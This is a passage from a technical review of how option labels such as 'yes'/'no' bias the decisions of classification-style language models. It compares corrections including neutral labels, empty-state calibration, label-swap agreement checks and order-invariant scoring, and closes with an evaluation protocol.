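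Sun and colleagues also recommend neutral labels, because exchanging them changes few of Laya's decisions. But few developers would deliberately write a request in which "yes" stands for the negative definition. In the aligned requests, Laya's balanced accuracy was 87.2% with yes/no, 84.2% with A/B and 83.7% with 0/1. For these questions, neutral labels therefore lower accuracy by about three points when "yes" and "no" fit the definitions, but prevent a large drop when they don't.

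Neutral letters can reduce accuracy much more in longer lists, where they halved Laya's. Letters also aren't neutral for every model, as Llama-3.1-8B's results with A and B showed, so a developer should try several sets of option names.

On this checkpoint, replacing the labels with A and B has almost the same effect as removing them from the input. A developer who uses a hosted model and can't edit its program can therefore probably get most of the benefit by renaming the options. With either method, the definitions have to contain everything the model needs. For example, the definition "other legal matters" may be enough beside the label "legal: other" but too vague by itself.

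### Setting aside disagreements

For the last correction in the table, the developer asks the model about each case twice, once with the fitting labels and once with A and B. If the two decisions agree, the program accepts the decision. Otherwise it sends the case to a person or a stronger model.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Cases set aside (%) | Accuracy on the rest (%) | Errors among the cases set aside (%) |
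|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, Typed-Decisions | 74.2 | 19.0 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| Laya, English | 79.1 | 19.5 | 91.0 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 20.0 | 93.6 | 80.2 |
| VON | 85.2 | 0 | 85.2 | – |

This method tests directly whether a decision depends on the labels, whereas a confidence threshold can accept the wrong answers when labels contradict their definitions. But the method can't detect an error that the model makes with both sets of labels. For the Typed-Decisions checkpoint, about a third of the original errors remain among the accepted cases. Song and colleagues found a similar limit when they varied the order of the options, since even answers that a model gave in all eight orders were often wrong.

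A short calculation shows why Azizi and colleagues prefer neutral labels where the task allows them. With two options, exactly one of two conflicting decisions is right. When the Typed-Decisions checkpoint disagreed with itself, the decision from the fitting labels was wrong 89.8% of the time, so the one from A and B was right 89.8% of the time. Using the A/B decision in those cases would give an overall accuracy of

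$$0.81 \times 89.2\% + 0.19 \times 89.8\% \approx 89.3\%,$$

which is what A and B achieve alone, with one call and nobody reviewing anything.

Azizi and colleagues therefore reserve this method for tasks whose labels must keep their meaning. That is sensible, but they report its value only on PolicyBench, where neutral labels work better. On a task where the class names help, the decision made with the labels A and B will be wrong more often, and the program may set aside many cases that the model had already got right.

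### Correcting with an empty state

Azizi and colleagues also tried Zhao and colleagues' correction for a constant pull. The program divides each real probability by the probability for an empty state, written ∅, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\tilde{p}(o_i \mid s) = \frac{p(o_i \mid s)\,/\,p(o_i \mid \varnothing)}{\sum_j p(o_j \mid s)\,/\,p(o_j \mid \varnothing)}$$

Suppose that "yes" has a probability of 0.7 for a real case and 0.8 for the empty state. The corrected weights are 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for "yes" and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for "no". The probability of "yes" becomes 0.875/(0.875 + 1.5), or about 0.37, and the answer changes to "no". The real case lowered the model's probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.7, so it counts as evidence for "no" after the correction.

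The program can store the empty-state result and reuse it for every case with the same question and options. If the definitions change with each request, it needs an extra call every time.

| Model (change in accuracy, points) | Fitting labels | A/B | Exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, Typed-Decisions | +3.9 | −4.2 | −4.9 |
| Laya, English | −7.5 | −4.0 | +6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.5 | +0.8 | +7.2 |
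| VON | −35.2 | −35.2 | −35.2 |

In the table, the English and Typed-Decisions Laya checkpoints are both sensitive to labels, but with fitting labels the correction helps one and harms the other. Azizi and colleagues advise using the correction only when the two-call test shows that labels affect the model, but a developer also needs some cases with known answers to find out whether the correction will help or harm.

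After the correction, VON's accuracy falls to exactly 50% with all three sets of labels. Azizi and colleagues explain that VON's answer to an empty ticket already depends on the definitions, so dividing by it removes information that VON needs. The formula suggests a more specific cause. For a given policy, the correction divides every ticket's odds by the same number, which keeps the tickets in the same order. Half of the tickets meet each policy, so this accuracy probably means that VON chose the same option for every ticket under a policy.

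That would happen if VON gave the empty ticket a more extreme probability than any real one. For the rule about Enterprise customers who want a refund, suppose VON gives the policy option a probability of 0.90 for a ticket that meets the rule, 0.10 for one that doesn't, and 0.02 for an empty ticket. The correction raises the first two to about 0.998 and 0.84, so VON would choose the policy option for both. The empty ticket was meant to contain no evidence, but it mentions neither a plan nor a refund, so it clearly doesn't meet the rule.

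A weaker correction would do less damage. Azizi and colleagues' general formula raises the empty-state probability to a power α, which they set to 1. An α of 0 leaves the answers unchanged, but no value of α can repair a reversed ranking. Teng and colleagues chose the strength of a similar correction using separate validation questions, and it raised the accuracy of their own models by only 0.1 points.

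### Training on randomised labels

The corrections described so far don't change the model's weights. Sun and colleagues suggest training a model on randomised labels so that it learns to follow the definitions. They expect this to take little compute for a model of Laya's size but haven't tested it.

In the simplified formula from the previous section, training on labels that always match their definitions favors both the definition's weight *d* and the label's weight *n*. If "yes" instead names the negative definition in half of the training cases, following the word helps in one half and hurts in the other, so only the definition is useful in every case.

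Training on random labels such as "xg6a6" would mostly teach a model to use definitions when the labels mean nothing, which Laya can already do. To reduce the bias toward "yes", the training probably has to include "yes" as a label for both kinds of definition. The resulting model might do worse on requests with short definitions and informative labels, for the same reason that Laya loses accuracy on film reviews when its labels are removed.

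An experiment by Teng and colleagues comes close to such a test. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on 9,100 decisions, listing the options under letters in a new random order each time so that no letter was a useful clue. They then measured the effect of the letters by reassigning them while leaving the options in place.

| Model (answers that changed with the letters, %) | Before training | After training |
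|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 9.1 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 3.8 |

The training reduced the influence of the letters without removing it. The researchers don't report the same test for a model trained on a fixed order, so some of the improvement may come from practice on the tasks. Letters have no ordinary meaning that could contradict a definition, so the influence of a word such as "yes" may be harder to reduce.

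Sun and colleagues also mention Lim and colleagues' curriculum for safety judges, which varies the rules but keeps the label names fixed. This could also teach a model to pay attention to the definitions, but Sun and colleagues didn't try it on Laya.

### Does removing order effects help with labels?

Two new methods guarantee that the order of the options can't change a decision. Teng and colleagues' Prism-1 trains and runs a language model to score each option separately. The model receives the state, the question and one candidate answer, and the score is the logarithm of its probability of "yes, this is correct" minus that of "no". The program processes all the candidates in one pass but blocks any exchange of information between them. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, and adding an irrelevant option can't change the relative odds of the others. On five test sets, Prism-1's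 accuracy was 79.5% with Gemma and 78.0% with Qwen. After the same training, the usual list of lettered options gave 80.4% with Gemma and 77.9% with Qwen.

This guarantee doesn't extend to labels. Prism-1's score for option *i* has the form

$$z_i = s(\text{state}, \text{question}, \text{option}_i),$$

where the text of the option may include a label as well as a definition. In three of the five test sets, Teng and colleagues gave the model both, joined by a colon as in Laya's rendering. The word "yes" in front of a negative definition could therefore still raise that option's score. They tested shuffled and added options, but not exchanged labels.

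Prism-1 could still make the problem easier to solve because it can evaluate each definition without a label, so a developer could leave the labels out, much as VON does. The model would need training first, since untrained versions answered only about 30% of the validation questions correctly. The method also suits definitions that make sense on their own. An option such as "None of the above applies" would be unsuitable because the model has no access to the options above it.

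The other method, Runoff, needs no training. In *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026), the model first scores each option alone. The program keeps the fewest top-scoring options that together hold 99% of the probability, but at least three if there are that many. It then lists these finalists in several orders, so that each appears in every position once, and averages each one's log probability across the orders. With 20 options and four finalists, the model processes 20 + 4² = 36 option texts, compared with 20² = 400 when averaging over 20 rotations of the full list.

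| Model (answers changed by a shuffle, %) | Usual answer | With Runoff |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8 | 0 |
| Laya | 30.6 | 0 |
| Mercury Decide | 9.8 | 1.4 |
| Jev | 5.3 | 0.9 |

The remaining changes in Jev and Mercury Decide occur because they can answer identical requests differently. Runoff was about as accurate as averaging over the full list, though it scored a few points lower on reasoning questions with the open language models.

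Huang and colleagues state that Runoff does not address a preference for certain option names. Runoff can cancel a constant preference for a letter, because each finalist appears under every letter once. But if an option's text begins with "yes", the word stays with the option and affects its score in every listing.

The averaging idea might work for labels if the program exchanged the labels instead of the positions. In the simplified formula, the average of the aligned and exchanged scores is

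$$\frac{(d+n)e + c + (d-n)e - c}{2} = de,$$

so the label's meaning and the constant pull both cancel. This would take two calls per case, and it assumes that the weights stay the same when the label contradicts the definition. Neither Azizi and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested it.

### How often researchers check

Tang and Zheng's audit shows how rarely the first studies of typed decision models looked for a label effect. They reviewed 28 papers posted between 19 and 24 September 2026, of which 27 evaluated a model, and counted how many of the papers to which a check applied had carried it out:

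| Check | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tested whether decisions stay the same under different labels | 1 of 27 |
| Compared the model with label probabilities from an ordinary language model | 5 of 26 |
| Compared individual decisions across repeated, reordered or reworded requests | 17 of 26 |
| Reported confidence intervals or significance tests for the main results | 15 of 27 |

The one paper in the first row is by Sun and colleagues. Many other researchers checked whether decisions were stable by reordering, rewording or repeating the request, but did not change the labels. Azizi and colleagues quote the first two counts and argue that the gaps are related. Researchers need a label test to see the effect, and an ordinary language model for comparison to tell whether it is specific to typed decision models.

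Most of the papers in the audit are about one version of one hosted model, and Tang and Zheng searched mainly a single preprint server. The count of 1 in 27 is out of date, since Azizi and colleagues, Rafe and Das, and Agrawal and Mamidi have all tested label changes. Tang and Zheng include such a test in their 14-item checklist for future studies. Sun and colleagues propose that developers publish a flip rate for exchanged labels next to the type-error rate, measured against neutral labels. Measuring it takes two extra passes through the model per question.

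### A protocol for an evaluator

1. Collect a few hundred real cases, including close ones, and find the correct answers for as many as possible. Fix the model version, the rendering and the readout.
2. Send each original request at least twice without changes. Count how many decisions change, and use as many repeats as there will be sets of labels.
3. Replace the labels with several neutral sets, such as letters, digits and random strings. Keep every definition in its place and record the probabilities by definition.
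4. Exchange the original labels between the definitions, again without moving the definitions, and do the same with a neutral pair as a control. Compare the flip rates with each other and with the repeat runs. Where the answers are known, also check whether the AUC falls below 0.5.
5. Repeat the requests with an empty state, and then with meaningless labels and no definitions. If the decisions hardly change in either test, agreement between the label sets is not evidence that the model follows the definitions.
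6. If the labels matter, compare the corrections on half of the cases with known answers and measure the chosen one on the other half. Start with neutral labels, which need no extra calls.
7. Run the test again whenever the model, the definitions or the software that writes the request changes.
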